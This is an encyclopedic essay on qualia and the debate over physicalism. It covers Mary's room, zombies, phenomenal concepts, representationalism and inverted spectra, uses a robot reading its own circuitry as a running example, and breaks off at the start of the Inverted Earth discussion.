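# Qualia, the dispute over whether they exist, and agents that describe their own perception

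## What qualia are said to be

Qualia (singular: quale) are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks to someone or the way coffee tastes. Philosophers disagree about what qualia are, how they fit into the world that physics describes, and whether there are any at all.

A robot with a camera can illustrate the problem. When the camera faces a ripe tomato, the robot's software logs "red here now". The robot then reads its own wiring diagram, probes the wire behind the camera's red-sensitive elements, and measures 0.7 volts when the tomato is in view and almost nothing when it is removed. The log now has two entries about the same moment, one about red and one about a voltage, and the robot must decide how they relate. They might describe the same thing in different vocabularies. The voltage might produce the red as something extra. The red might belong to the tomato and not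 exist anywhere inside the robot. Or the first entry might be a mistake, even if it is useful for sorting fruit. People face the same puzzle but know less about their own wiring, and they talked about red long before anyone knew about neurons.

Whether the robot feels anything is part of the dispute. In *Quining Qualia* (1988), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a similar machine that takes a sample of wine through a funnel and types out a chemical assay and a verdict ("a flamboyant and velvety Pinot"). It might be more accurate and consistent than human tasters, but many people still feel sure that it would lack something human tasters have. Dennett wrote that anyone who shares that conviction believes in qualia in the sense he wanted to demolish.

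### A thin sense and a thick sense

In the thin sense, a quale is just a felt quality of an experience. Dennett's first definition is about this thin. He calls qualia "the ways things seem to us", and gives the example of a glass of milk at sunset. The way it looks to you at that moment is one quale, and the way it tastes is another. Hardly anyone denies that qualia in this sense exist. Michael Tye takes their existence for granted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Qualia*.

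The thick sense adds four claims, which Dennett collected from the philosophical tradition in order to attack them.

- Qualia are ineffable. However eloquent you are, you cannot tell another person exactly how the milk tastes to you.
- They are intrinsic, which means that an experience has them on its own account and not through its relations to other things. Amy Kind, in *Qualia* (2026), compares mass with weight: an object has its mass whatever surrounds it, but has its weight only because of gravity.
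- They are private. No outside test, whether of behaviour or of the brain, could compare yours with anyone else's.
- The person who has them knows them directly, without inference or instruments.

If "red here now" names something with all four features, no probe reading could be evidence about it, and the robot could never check an answer to its question. If the phrase names a quale only in the thin sense, whether the robot could check an answer is still open.

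People can also seem to disagree about qualia when they are using the word in different senses. Suppose Anna and Ben look at the tomato. Anna says that there are obviously qualia, because the tomato looks some way to her. Ben says that there are none, meaning that nothing in her has the four features. Both could be right. Similarly, Tye takes qualia for granted and Dennett says that there are none, but Dennett accepts that conscious experience is real and has properties, and Tye denies that introspection reveals any intrinsic felt properties of experiences.

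Tye distinguishes four uses of the word "qualia". The broadest covers whatever an experience is like for the person having it. C. I. Lewis, who did much to spread the term in 1929, applied it to properties of sense data, the private inner pictures that some theories of perception posited. A third use, which Tye thinks is now perhaps the most common, covers intrinsic features of experience that represent nothing and that alone determine what the experience is like. The narrowest, which he attributes to Dennett, also makes qualia ineffable, non-physical and immune to error. Tye recommends caution about philosophers who say they oppose qualia, because someone can reject qualia in the last three senses and still accept them in the first.

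Sorting out the vocabulary does not remove the whole disagreement. Sydney Shoemaker offered a deliberately mild definition of qualia as the phenomenal features that make experiences resemble and differ from one another. Dennett replied that he did not know what "phenomenal" was supposed to mean there, and suspected that any explanation would bring back the ineffable and private properties. He objects to the everyday idea as well as to philosophers' refinements of it.

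### The main positions, and what each implies for the robot

Much of the doubt about qualia comes from the hope for a naturalistic account of perception, which would explain seeing red in terms the sciences already use, such as light, receptors, signals and computation. Physicalism, the general view behind that hope, holds that everything that exists is physical or is fixed by the physical facts. Functionalism defines a mental state by its causes, its relations to other mental states and its effects on behaviour. On this view, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and causes a desire for relief and cries of "ouch". Introspection is whatever process lets a system form judgements about its own current states. A routine that monitors a robot's visual processing and logs "I am seeing red" would count as introspection, but touching a probe to a wire would not, at least in the usual sense.

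In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), Keith Frankish compares three positions on experience to three responses to a person who seems to move objects by thought alone. Radical realism is like accepting the power and revising physics to make room for it. Conservative realism is like accepting the power but explaining it by known forces such as electromagnetism. Illusionism is like denying the power and looking for the trick.

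**Dualist realism.** Dualists are the most familiar radical realists. Descartes held that the mind is a different kind of thing from the body. More recently, David Chalmers, and Frank Jackson in his work of the 1980s and early 1990s, argued that experiences have non-physical qualities. A dualist would tell the robot that red and 0.7 volts are two things, perhaps connected by a law of nature, and that the probe measures only the voltage. The wiring diagram alone would not show whether the robot has a red quale at all. But the voltage and the software seem enough to explain why the word "red" appeared in the log. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, it is hard to see what the quale contributed. Tye counts this among the severe problems for anyone who takes qualia to be non-physical.

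**Physicalist realists** hold that qualia exist and are physical, or at least nothing over and above the physical. Identity theorists hold that each type of experience is a type of brain state, in the way that heat is the motion of molecules. They might say that the human experience of red is a state of neurons, so whatever the robot has at 0.7 volts is something else. A functionalist such as William Lycan would say that the material makes no difference. On this view, the robot sees red if red things cause the voltage, the voltage leads the robot to group tomatoes with strawberries and to stop at red lights, and it interacts with the robot's other states as seeing red does in people.

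The labels fit individual philosophers only roughly. J. J. C. Smart's 1959 paper is a standard reference for the identity theory, but Frankish notes that Smart denied that phenomenal properties exist, as did U. T. Place, another early physicalist, who called them mythological.

**Representationalism.** Gilbert Harman, Fred Dretske and Tye hold that what an experience is like consists in what it represents. On this view, the robot's "Red here now" describes the surface of the tomato. The voltage that carries this description need not be red, just as the ink in the word "red" need not be. Many representationalists add that what a state represents depends partly on its connections to things outside the system. If so, the robot could not learn what the 0.7 volts represents just by measuring its own components. It would also have to look at what usually causes that voltage. Representationalists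 accept that qualia exist in the thin sense, but reject qualia as Ned Block and Christopher Peacocke defend them, as intrinsic features of experience that represent nothing.

**Eliminativism and illusionism.** Eliminativists about qualia hold that there are none. They would let the robot keep its claims about the voltage and the tomato, but not any claim about a felt red inside it. Illusionists also deny that qualia exist, and they try to explain why we seem to have them. Dennett, Nicholas Humphrey, Georges Rey and Frankish have defended versions of illusionism. Frankish avoids the word "eliminativism" because it suggests that belief in qualia is merely a bad theory, and that talk of beliefs and desires must be abandoned too.

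His own proposal applies quite directly to circuitry. He calls a physical property quasi-phenomenal when introspection typically misrepresents it as a felt quality. Quasi-phenomenal redness is the property that typically triggers the judgement that one is having a felt red. So an illusionist could tell the robot that the 0.7 volts, or some messier pattern further along, triggers its reports of an inner red. The illusionist could add that these reports leave out nearly everything about the circuit and describe the rest as something simple.

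Frankish separates this from a weaker view, which holds that felt qualities are real and physical, and that introspection misrepresents them only by making them seem ineffable, private and so on. That weaker view is really physicalist realism. He doubts it is stable, because its defenders need a notion of felt quality stronger than "quasi-phenomenal" but weak enough for ordinary science to explain.

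Most of these positions are compatible with the same measurements. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report on whether AI systems could be conscious, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) separate the "hard problem" of what consciousness is from the "mapping problem" of which features of a system's organisation go with which experiences. They argue that researchers can work on the mapping problem without settling the metaphysics. A dualist and a functionalist can agree that 0.7 volts goes with red in this robot and disagree only about why. Anyone who denies that there is a discoverable mapping would not accept this, and a strict reading of "private" comes close to that denial. To learn the mapping from evidence, a robot would need a bridge hypothesis, a revisable belief about how its perceptual data correspond to physical states.

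### What philosophers believed in 2020

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, which views they accept or lean toward. Of the 1,785 respondents, 1,020 answered the question about consciousness and 1,323 answered the question about perceptual experience. The percentages below come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Respondents could endorse several answers, so the last column includes only those who chose a single answer. "Other" covers everyone who did not choose exactly one of the listed views.

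| Consciousness | Usual meaning | Accept or lean toward | Only this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | An experience is the state it is because of its causal role | 33.0% | 29.5% |
| Dualism | Experience is something non-physical | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Identity theory | Each type of experience is a type of brain state | 13.3% | 11.5% |
| Panpsychism | Mentality is a basic feature of reality, found everywhere | 7.5% | 6.1% |
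| Eliminativism | Consciousness, at least as usually conceived, does not exist | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| Other | | 29.1% | |

| Perceptual experience | Usual meaning | Accept or lean toward | Only this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | What an experience is like depends on what it represents | 39.3% | 36.1% |
| Disjunctivism | Seeing a tomato and hallucinating one are different kinds of state, even if nobody could tell them apart from the inside | 15.6% | 13.8% |
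| Qualia theory | Experiences have intrinsic felt features that represent nothing | 15.1% | 13.3% |
| Sense-datum theory | We perceive things by way of private mental objects | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| Other | | 32.9% | |

The meanings in the tables are the usual ones in the literature. The planning document, *PhilPapers Survey 2020* (2020), lists the options without definitions, so respondents may have read them differently. "Qualia theory" names one account of perception, and a representationalist who chose another option can still believe in qualia in the thin sense, so the 15% figure doesn't measure how many philosophers believe in qualia.

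The 4.5% for eliminativism is about as hard to interpret, because illusionism was not on the list. An illusionist could have chosen eliminativism, functionalism (since illusionists explain our judgements about experience in functional terms) or "other". A functionalist who thinks that nothing is ineffable or private would not be counted as an eliminativist either. So the share of philosophers who reject qualia in the thick sense is probably a good deal higher than 4.5%. The consciousness question was also one of 60 extra questions, each of which went to at least a sixth of respondents. Those who answered it were partly self-selected, since most had volunteered to answer more than the minimum.

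On the survey's general question about the mind, 52% of respondents favoured physicalism and 32% non-physicalism. On whether there is a hard problem of consciousness, 62% said yes and 30% said no. Quite a few philosophers must think both that the mind is physical and that experience poses a special difficulty, unless very different people answered the two questions.

In autumn 2020, 82% of respondents rejected or leaned against the claim that some AI systems of the time were conscious, and 3% accepted or leaned toward it. On the same claim about future AI systems, 39% were in favour and 27% against. Most of the respondents could not yet have talked to a capable language model.

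## Arguments that a physical account leaves experience out

Much of the case against physicalism rests on two thought experiments. In one, a scientist knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen colour. In the other, a being matches a conscious person atom for atom but feels nothing. Both arguments start from what someone could work out or imagine and end with a claim about what exists, and most of the dispute is over that step.

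### The knowledge argument

Frank Jackson introduced Mary in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). She grows up in a black-and-white room and learns about the world from a black-and-white television. Eventually she knows everything in completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, including the causal role of every brain state. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn what it is like to see red.

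His argument needs several steps, and different critics reject different ones:

1. Before she leaves, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision, and everything that follows from those facts by reasoning alone.
2. When she first sees red, she learns something.
3. What she learns is that something is the case. It is more than a skill or a first encounter.
4. The fact is new to her. She did not already know it in other terms.
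5. So there is a fact about colour vision that does not follow from the physical facts by reasoning alone (from 1 to 4).
6. If physicalism is true, there is no such fact.
7. So physicalism is false.

Philosophers had made similar claims before. In 1925 C. D. Broad imagined an archangel who knew everything about the chemistry of ammonia but not how it smells. A physicalist could deny, without further explanation, that the archangel would be ignorant of the smell. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* explains that Mary's case is harder to dismiss, because anyone who says she knew all along has to explain why she seems to learn something when she leaves the room. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge* mentions an essay on the thought experiment by Knut Nordby, a colour-blind scientist who studied colour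 vision and was therefore in a position similar to Mary's.

Premise 6 may seem too strong, because nobody could have worked out that water is H2O without doing chemistry, and a physicalist might likewise not expect to work out experience from physics. Jackson replied in 1995 that the deduction fails only when the physical description is incomplete. "H2O covers most of the planet" does not by itself imply that water does, but it does once we add that H2O is the clear, nearly tasteless stuff that fills the lakes and that people call "water". A complete physical description would include all of that. So if physicalism is true, Jackson argued, a complete description should also let Mary deduce what red is like. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker are among those who deny that even the facts about water follow from microphysics by reasoning alone.

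**The ability reply** rejects premise 3. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow held that knowing what red is like consists in being able to imagine, remember and recognise it. On this view, Mary gains these abilities without learning a new fact, as someone might learn to ride a bicycle after reading every book about bicycles. But Mary's new knowledge behaves like knowledge of a fact. Brian Loar noticed that she can reason with it, thinking for example that if seeing red is like *this*, then it is not like *that*. A skill such as cycling can't be used as a premise in this way. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* also argues that Mary can imagine red because she knows what it is like, so the knowledge cannot consist in the abilities.

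**The acquaintance reply** also rejects premise 3. According to Earl Conee, Mary becomes acquainted with red as a traveller becomes acquainted with a city by going there. If "acquaintance" means only having a new experience, everyone agrees that Mary has one, but this does not explain what she learned. If it means a kind of knowledge, the reply's defenders have to show that this knowledge contains no facts, and it is not clear that they can.

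Dennett rejects premise 2. Suppose someone tries to trick Mary by greeting her with a blue banana. Most people expect her to conclude that this is what yellow looks like. Dennett argues that they underestimate what complete physical knowledge would include. Mary could scan her own brain, see that it is doing what other people's brains do when they look at blue things, and spot the trick. This shows that she could name the colour, but not that she knew beforehand what blue would be like, since she runs the scan while she is already looking at the banana. Dennett would say that a question seems to remain because we fail to imagine knowing that much, and it is hard to see how anyone with an ordinary amount of knowledge could check whether he is right.

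A few philosophers reject premise 1 because they think no one can learn some physical facts from lectures. Terence Horgan, for example, counted facts about experience as high-level physical facts, so on his view Mary would have missed some physical facts. Chalmers responds by counting only microphysical facts as physical, and it is harder to explain why Mary could not learn those from a screen.

### Jackson changes his mind

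In the late 1990s Jackson himself became a physicalist, mainly because of an argument about the causes of beliefs. In *Postscript on Qualia* he proposed a rough maxim that people should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. When Mary sees red, light enters her eyes, her brain changes, and a memory trace remains, which is how she still knows what red is like the next day. If that physical account is complete, her new belief gives her no reason to believe in anything non-physical. Jackson added that a false memory trace would have given her the same knowledge, so it was a mistake to say that only someone who has seen red can know what it is like.

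In 1982 Jackson tried to answer this worry with an analogy. A report in one newspaper can be good evidence that another newspaper carries a similar report, even though neither caused the other, because both result from the same event. Similarly, the brain might cause both qualia and the behaviour that seems to reveal them. Jackson later thought the analogy failed. We can reason from one newspaper to another only because newspapers have affected us in the past and we have learned how they work. We could not have learned about qualia in this way if they affect nothing.

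Jackson also needed to explain why Mary seems to learn something. Information about relations usually takes time to acquire. A visitor to Chicago has to collect a lot of records to find out whether the weather is typical for the season, whereas we can see at a glance that a thing is round. Jackson suggested that a colour experience represents complicated relational facts, but that we take these facts in as quickly as we see roundness, so we mistake them for a simple intrinsic feature. No physical description mentions such a feature, so we conclude that it is non-physical. On this view, Mary could have deduced what red is like before she left, so Jackson now rejects premise 4 and keeps premise 6.

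Jackson's maxim will not persuade dualists who think that qualia act on the brain. It counts against non-physical qualia only if physical causes fully explain Mary's new belief, which these dualists deny. Jackson simply states that their form of dualism is false.

### The zombie argument

A zombie, in the philosophical sense, is a physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no experiences. It winces when it stubs its toe and it can write a book about qualia. Let P be the complete physical description of our world, and let Q be some truth about experience, such as that someone is in pain. Balog (2012), in *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, sets out Chalmers's argument roughly as follows:

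1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If that is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If it is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

Something is metaphysically possible if it could have been the case in the broadest sense, even under different laws of nature. Pigs that fly like birds are probably possible in this sense. Premise 3 follows from the definition of physicalism. If the physical facts fix all the others, no world could share our physics and lack our experiences.

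In Premise 1, a situation is conceivable, at a minimum, if even ideal reasoning could not rule it out without evidence (Chalmers 2006, *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*). A student may think she can conceive of a largest prime number, but it is not conceivable in this sense, because a short proof shows that there isn't one. Chalmers uses the term "type-A materialists" for physicalists who think that zombies are inconceivable in the same sense. Some of them accept functionalism as an account of what "pain" means, namely a state with certain causes and effects. A zombie has such a state, so on their view it is in pain, and describing it as having no experience is contradictory.

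Most critics accept premise 1 and attack premise 2, relying on Saul Kripke's work from the early 1970s. Reasoning alone could not rule out that water is something other than H2O. But given that water is H2O, Kripke argued, it could not have been anything else, and a planet with some other clear liquid in its rivers would have no water. So a thing can be conceivable and still impossible. Type-B materialists, as Chalmers calls them, say this is true of zombies, which David Papineau says not even God could make.

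Chalmers replies that someone who tries to conceive of water without H2O is conceiving of a possible world, in which the rivers contain another clear, drinkable liquid, usually called XYZ. The only mistake is to call that liquid water. By analogy, someone who conceives of a zombie should also be conceiving of a possible world, one that shares our physics but lacks whatever feels like pain. Since whatever feels like pain is pain, that world is a zombie world, and so a zombie world is possible.

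The general version of this reply uses two-dimensional semantics, a theory on which we can ask two questions about a word and a possible world. The first is what the word would refer to if that world turned out to be ours. For a world with XYZ in place of H2O, "water" would refer to XYZ. The second is what our word, with the reference it actually has, picks out in that world. "Water" picks out nothing there, because that world has no water. Chalmers thinks the two answers differ for "water" but are the same for "pain". Critics such as Block and Stalnaker reject this account of ordinary words, but Balog points out that rejecting it does not remove the puzzle. Once we know what H2O does, it makes no sense to suggest that water is a separate thing that always accompanies it, but it still makes sense to suggest that pain is a separate thing that always accompanies a certain brain state.

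### One property, two concepts

Type-B materialists therefore need to explain what is special about pain without adding anything non-physical. Many say the difference lies in our concepts. A phenomenal concept is a concept of an experience, acquired by having that experience and attending to it. Loar, who gave the best-known early version of the idea in 1990, compared it to the way a hiker can recognise a certain kind of cactus ("one of *those*") without knowing any botany. A botanist's theory might describe the same kind of cactus without the hiker realising it. Similarly, a phenomenal concept of red and a neuroscientist's concept could refer to the same property. On this view, Mary gains a new way of thinking about something she already knew, and premise 4 of the knowledge argument is false.

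Papineau, in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, describes how a phenomenal concept might work. Suppose you see a bird with a missing claw eating seeds in your garden. Your visual system stores a template, which becomes active again when you later see or imagine the bird. What you are thinking about depends on what kind of information you attach to the template. If you expect the claw to be missing next time, you are thinking about that particular bird. If you expect similar birds to eat seeds too, you are thinking about the species. If you expect the thing to vanish when you shut your eyes and blur when you are tired, you are thinking about your own visual experience. Before she left her room, Mary had no template for red because nothing red had ever activated her visual system. She could therefore refer to seeing red in other ways, but could not think "seeing red is *that* experience".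 If people were born with the templates, she could have had that thought in her room.

Whether Mary learns a new fact on this account depends partly on how finely we distinguish facts. In *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, Carruthers and Veillet allow that she learns new facts in the sense that she has new true thoughts, but these may be about the same physical states as her old ones. Someone who distinguishes facts this finely should keep premise 4 and reject premise 6, because a physicalist need not hold that every true thought follows from the physical ones by reasoning alone.

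The same account is supposed to explain why zombies are conceivable. Carruthers and Veillet call phenomenal concepts conceptually isolated, meaning that reasoning alone can't reveal any connection between them and physical or functional concepts. However long a physical description gets, we can always think "all that could be true, and *this* could be missing", even if "this" refers to something the description already covers.

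Papineau also offers an explanation of why physicalism seems wrong even to people who accept it, including himself. Thinking about pain with a phenomenal concept requires feeling or imagining pain, so the thought itself hurts a little, while thinking about neurons does not. A thought can be about a feeling without containing it, just as people can think about measles without catching it. But it is easy to assume that because a thought about neurons doesn't contain the feeling of pain, it isn't about that feeling.

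On this account, the robot's "red here now" and "0.7 volts" might be two labels for one state. Its measurements would fit dualism equally well, so the robot would need another reason, such as simplicity, to prefer one state to two. In *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts*, Polcyn (2007) raises a related objection that even if two such different concepts can refer to one property, Loar does not explain why they do.

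### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers has a more general objection, which applies whatever special feature phenomenal concepts are supposed to have. Let C be the claim that people have concepts with that feature. A physicalist needs C to explain our epistemic situation, which covers whether our beliefs about experience are true, whether they are justified, and whether they tell us anything substantial. C must also have a physical explanation, or the mystery has only moved from experiences to concepts. Chalmers argues that C cannot meet both demands:

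1. If we can conceive of P without C, then P does not explain C.
2. If we cannot conceive of P without C, then C does not explain our epistemic situation.
3. So either P does not explain C, or C does not explain our epistemic situation.

Premise 1 depends on a demanding standard of explanation, which says that if a physical explanation is good, we can't conceive of the physical facts without the thing they explain. Most type-B materialists accept something like this standard, because they agree that experience lacks such an explanation.

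The case for premise 2 compares Mary with her zombie twin. If we cannot conceive of P without C, then zombies have the special concepts too. When zombie Mary leaves her room and sees a tomato, she can now sort red things from green ones, and perhaps she can think "I am in *this* state now". But there is nothing it is like for her to see red, so according to Chalmers she has nothing further to discover, while Mary does. Since both have the concepts, the concepts cannot explain this difference.

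Carruthers and Veillet answer that Zombie Mary learns as much as Mary does, but about something else. They borrow a comparison from Chalmers. Oscar lives on Earth, and his twin lives on a planet whose rivers contain XYZ instead of water. Both truly say "water is refreshing", but about different liquids. In the same way, a zombie that says "I am conscious" may be saying something true about its own states, which philosophers have named schmenomenal states. Chalmers thinks this changes the subject, because when we conceive of a zombie, we conceive of a creature with nothing there to know, rather than one with something different but just as good to know about.

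Carruthers and Veillet then ask what Chalmers's zombie twin would think. The twin has conceptually isolated concepts, so he can conceive of a zombie version of himself and will insist that it lacks something he has. Since the twin has no phenomenal states, his concepts must explain why he can conceive of this second zombie. The real Chalmers has the same kind of concepts and gives the same arguments, so Carruthers and Veillet conclude that the concepts explain his thoughts too.

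This seems to explain why people *judge* that zombies are conceivable. It is less clear that it helps physicalists who believe in qualia. Chalmers allows that such a strategy might explain our belief in a gap, but he thinks it belongs to type-A materialists, who say that the belief is false. An illusionist could adopt it.

Papineau accepts both horns of the dilemma. He says we can think about phenomenal concepts, as we can about pain, either in terms of how they feel or in terms of what they do. In the first case, a new gap opens between physics and the concepts, and he explains it exactly as he explained the old one. In the second, zombies have the concepts, but he thinks zombies are impossible, so he sees no reason to worry about how they would differ from us. A harder case is a silicon copy of a person that does everything the person does but lacks consciousness, as it might if consciousness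 depends on carbon. Papineau doubts that such a copy is possible, but he is prepared to say that it would know its own silicon states just as we know our experiences, and that philosophers among such copies could complain that we were missing something.

Balog concedes more, agreeing that a purely physical description of phenomenal concepts does not explain Mary's knowledge, and that a description that does explain it, by mentioning how experiences feel, has no physical explanation of the kind Chalmers wants. But she says this is only another gap in explanation. To conclude that something non-physical exists, Chalmers has to assume that such gaps reflect gaps in the world, which is the assumption the appeal to phenomenal concepts was meant to challenge. Each side can answer the other if it keeps its own starting assumption. Balog calls this a stalemate and thinks it is enough to keep physicalism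 tenable. Chalmers would agree that the dilemma does not refute physicalism. He concludes that phenomenal concepts do not support it, and Balog's concessions make that hard to deny, at least for her version. Physicalists who want more than a stalemate need other arguments, and the usual ones are about simplicity and causation.

### What would follow if the arguments were sound

If either argument is sound, the physical facts do not determine the facts about experience, which would rule out every form of physicalism. But the arguments need only the thin sense of "quale", so they do not show that qualia are ineffable or private. Nor do they show that people have souls, since a brain could have both physical and non-physical properties. Laws of nature might still link each experience to a brain state, which would let a scientist predict experiences from brain scans.

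These arguments leave open whether qualia cause anything. In "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982), Jackson held that they have no physical effects, a view called epiphenomenalism. Philosophers dispute whether someone can hold that view and also say that Mary *knows* about her qualia. Barry Loewer and Papineau, whose reasoning Balog reports, argue that an opponent of physicalism has only two other choices. They can say that some physical events have two sufficient causes, one physical and one non-physical, or they can deny that physical events always have sufficient physical causes, so that qualia can affect what the brain does.

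Someone could accept every premise of the zombie argument and still not know whether people talk about qualia because they have them. Chalmers's zombie twin, a physical duplicate of him without experience, writes the same papers about consciousness. If physical causes are enough to move Chalmers's hands, the papers would exist with or without qualia. If they are not enough, then qualia helped cause the papers in our world, and in the zombie world the same hands move without a sufficient cause. That would be strange, but the argument requires only that we can conceive of it. Explaining why people talk about qualia is part of what Chalmers calls the meta-problem of consciousness.

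## Explaining how things look by what perception represents

Physicalists who want to explain what the felt red of an experience is, and not just why it seems to escape physics, often turn to representationalism, the view that what an experience is like consists in what it represents. If this view is right, they don't need to find anything red in the brain. They still have to explain how a brain state can represent something, and many think that causes and functions can explain that.

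William Lycan introduces representationalism with a puzzle about after-images in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000). After a red flash bulb goes off, Bertie sees a green blob hanging in the room. Nothing in the room or in his brain is green. If he is nevertheless experiencing a green thing, it seems the thing must be non-physical. Representationalists answer that Bertie's visual system represents a green blob that does not exist, just as a story can be about a dragon. On this view, the green is the colour the blob would have if it existed.

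### Looking through experience

The best-known argument for representationalism comes from Harman's *The Intrinsic Quality of Experience* (1990). He asked readers to look at a tree and try to attend to intrinsic features of their experience. He predicted that they would find only features of the tree, including its position relative to them. Philosophers call this the transparency of experience.

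Harman thought that people who believe in intrinsic qualia often confuse the properties of what they see with the properties of their seeing it, as if the ink in the word "red" had to be red. To get from this to the conclusion that experiences have no other felt features, the argument needs two premises:

1. If an experience has felt features besides the properties it represents, we can find them by introspection.
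2. Introspection never reveals any.

Blurred vision is a common objection to premise 2. When short-sighted people take off their glasses, their experience of a road sign changes, although the sign does not seem to have grown fuzzy edges. Tye replies that the blurred experience represents less, because it leaves open exactly where the edges are. Someone with good eyesight who looks at a blurry painting has a different experience, which represents the edges as fuzzy. Christopher Peacocke objects with the example of two trees that look equally tall although the nearer one takes up more of the visual field. Tye answers that vision also represents the angle each tree fills.

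Moods and pains are harder to explain by what they represent. Anxiety might represent that something bad is about to happen, but that seems to leave out much of how it feels. Lycan allows that pain has an awfulness beyond the bodily disturbance it represents. Morphine can remove the awfulness and leave the sensation. He explains the awfulness by its effects, such as the desire for the pain to stop. This account keeps pain physical but gives up the claim that representation explains the whole feeling.

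Brian Loar, in *Transparent Experience and the Availability of Qualia*, accepts that ordinary vision is transparent but thinks we can discern qualia by attending to our experience in another way. Daniel Stoljar concludes in *The Argument from Diaphanousness* that the argument poses little threat to belief in qualia. The observation about the tree supports the claim that vision represents things outside us, which hardly any believers in qualia deny. Representationalists also need to explain how a physical state could represent red.

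### From a tomato's surface to its look

Dretske and Tye each offered such an account in 1995. Their accounts are called tracking theories because they explain what a sensory state represents by what it keeps track of. The rings of a tree carry information about its age, since their number normally depends on how many years it has lived. A fuel gauge also has the function of carrying information, so it is wrong if it sticks at "full" while the tank empties. Dretske held that evolution gave sensory states functions of this kind, and that the character of an experience is the property that the sensory state has the function of carrying information about. Tye relied more on what would cause a state under good conditions.

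For a ripe tomato, the account goes roughly like this:

1. The skin absorbs much of the short- and medium-wavelength light and reflects much of the long-wavelength light.
2. The reflected light reaches three kinds of cone cell in the retina. The cones most sensitive to long wavelengths respond more strongly, compared with the others, than they would to grass.
3. Nerve cells compare these responses. The visual system also takes the surroundings into account, so the result changes little when a cloud covers the sun.
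4. The visual system enters a state, which we can call R. Under normal conditions R occurs when a surface of this kind is in view, and it has the function of indicating such surfaces.
5. Other parts of the brain use R to form the belief that the tomato is ripe, or to guide a hand toward it.
6. The tomato looks red.

On a tracking theory, step 6 adds nothing further. The tomato's looking red consists in R occurring, with its function, in a system that uses it in these ways. If someone hallucinates a tomato, R occurs with no tomato present, and the look is the same because R represents the same property. Jackson's later explanation of what happens to Mary also relied on the idea that colour experiences represent features of the world.

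Representing red is not enough to make something look red. Someone who writes "rouge" on a blackboard represents red, but nothing looks red as a result. Dretske therefore requires a sensory representation of a kind built into the system. Tye requires one that does not depend on concepts and is ready to affect beliefs. Even these requirements may not be enough for a conscious experience. Lycan describes a daydreaming driver who brakes at a red light without being aware of its redness. He is willing to say that the red quality occurred anyway, so on his view awareness of the quality needs a separate explanation. Anyone who hoped that representation would explain why seeing red feels like something will probably think that Lycan has moved the difficulty to explaining this awareness.

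It is also hard to say which property R tracks, because surfaces that reflect light quite differently can look the same red in daylight. A tracking theorist can say that R indicates a large class of reflectances, but those reflectances may have little in common apart from their effect on eyes like ours. If so, red depends more on the perceiver than Harman's example of the tree suggested.

### The inverted spectrum

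In 1689 John Locke imagined that a violet might look to one man the way a marigold looks to another. Both men would have learned to call violets "blue" and marigolds "yellow", so neither would notice the difference. In the usual modern version, ripe tomatoes give Ben the kind of experience that grass gives Anna, and grass gives him the kind that tomatoes give her.

Sydney Shoemaker and Ned Block tried to reach this case gradually, starting with one person. Alex Byrne lays out their reasoning in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*:

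1. Someone could wake up one morning to find that red and green things had swapped their looks.
2. He could learn to use colour words as everyone else does, while remembering that tomatoes used to look different.
3. He could then forget how things used to look, and behave just as he would have if nothing but the memory loss had happened.
4. If that is possible, someone could have been inverted from birth.

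Dennett and others doubt steps 2 and 3. If a man sorts, names and reacts to colours exactly as he used to, it is not obvious that he should trust his memory that tomatoes once looked different, since he might have misremembered. Once he loses that memory too, nothing he could notice would indicate that he is still inverted.

If inversion is possible, it creates a problem for representationalism. Suppose Ben was inverted at birth and he and Anna are looking at the same tomato.

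1. Neither of them misperceives its colour.
2. The tomato is red and no other colour.
3. So it looks red to both of them.
4. But what it is like for Anna to see it differs from what it is like for Ben.
5. If representationalism is true, that difference must be a difference in the colours their experiences represent.
6. So representationalism is false.

Premise 1 has some support. Ben can pick out ripe fruit as well as Anna can, red things have reliably caused the same kind of state in him all his life, and he means red when he says "red". The argument works even if Anna and Ben aren't physical or functional duplicates, so it requires less than the zombie argument does.

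Many representationalists reject premise 1 anyway and say that Ben misperceives the tomato. That is easier to defend if his visual system also works differently from most people's. Shoemaker rejects premise 5. He thinks vision represents other properties besides colours, such as a disposition to cause a certain kind of experience. The tomato can have two such properties, one that Anna's experience represents and one that Ben's does. Joseph Levine points out that this explains the felt quality in terms of a property, and the property in terms of experiences with that felt quality. He does not think the circle is vicious, but he concludes that Shoemaker's view does not reduce felt qualities to anything else. Chalmers also rejects premise 5, but he says both experiences represent the same red in different ways, just as "Michael Caine" and "Maurice Micklewhite" name the same man.

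A relativist about colour says that the tomato is red for Anna and green for Ben, so both see it correctly and their experiences still represent different things. Shoemaker finds this implausible. If everyone's experiences swapped overnight, relativism would seem to imply that grass had become red, although nothing had happened to the grass.

Even people with normal colour vision see colours slightly differently. Byrne cites a 1968 experiment in which Leo Hurvich and colleagues asked 50 people to find a pure green, one that was neither bluish nor yellowish. Their choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres, and a light 15 nanometres from a person's choice looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to that person. So one light can look pure green to Anna and bluish to someone else with normal colour vision. A representationalist has to say either that one of them is wrong or that they represent slightly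 different properties. This seems to me a more serious difficulty than Ben's case, because nobody can dismiss it as imaginary.

### Inverted Earth

Block (1990), in *Inverted Earth*, turned the case around. He kept the person's inner state fixed and inverted the surroundings:

1. On Inverted Earth everything has the complementary colour of its counterpart here. The sky is yellow and grass is red. The inhabitants' colour words are switched as well, so they call their yellow sky "blue".
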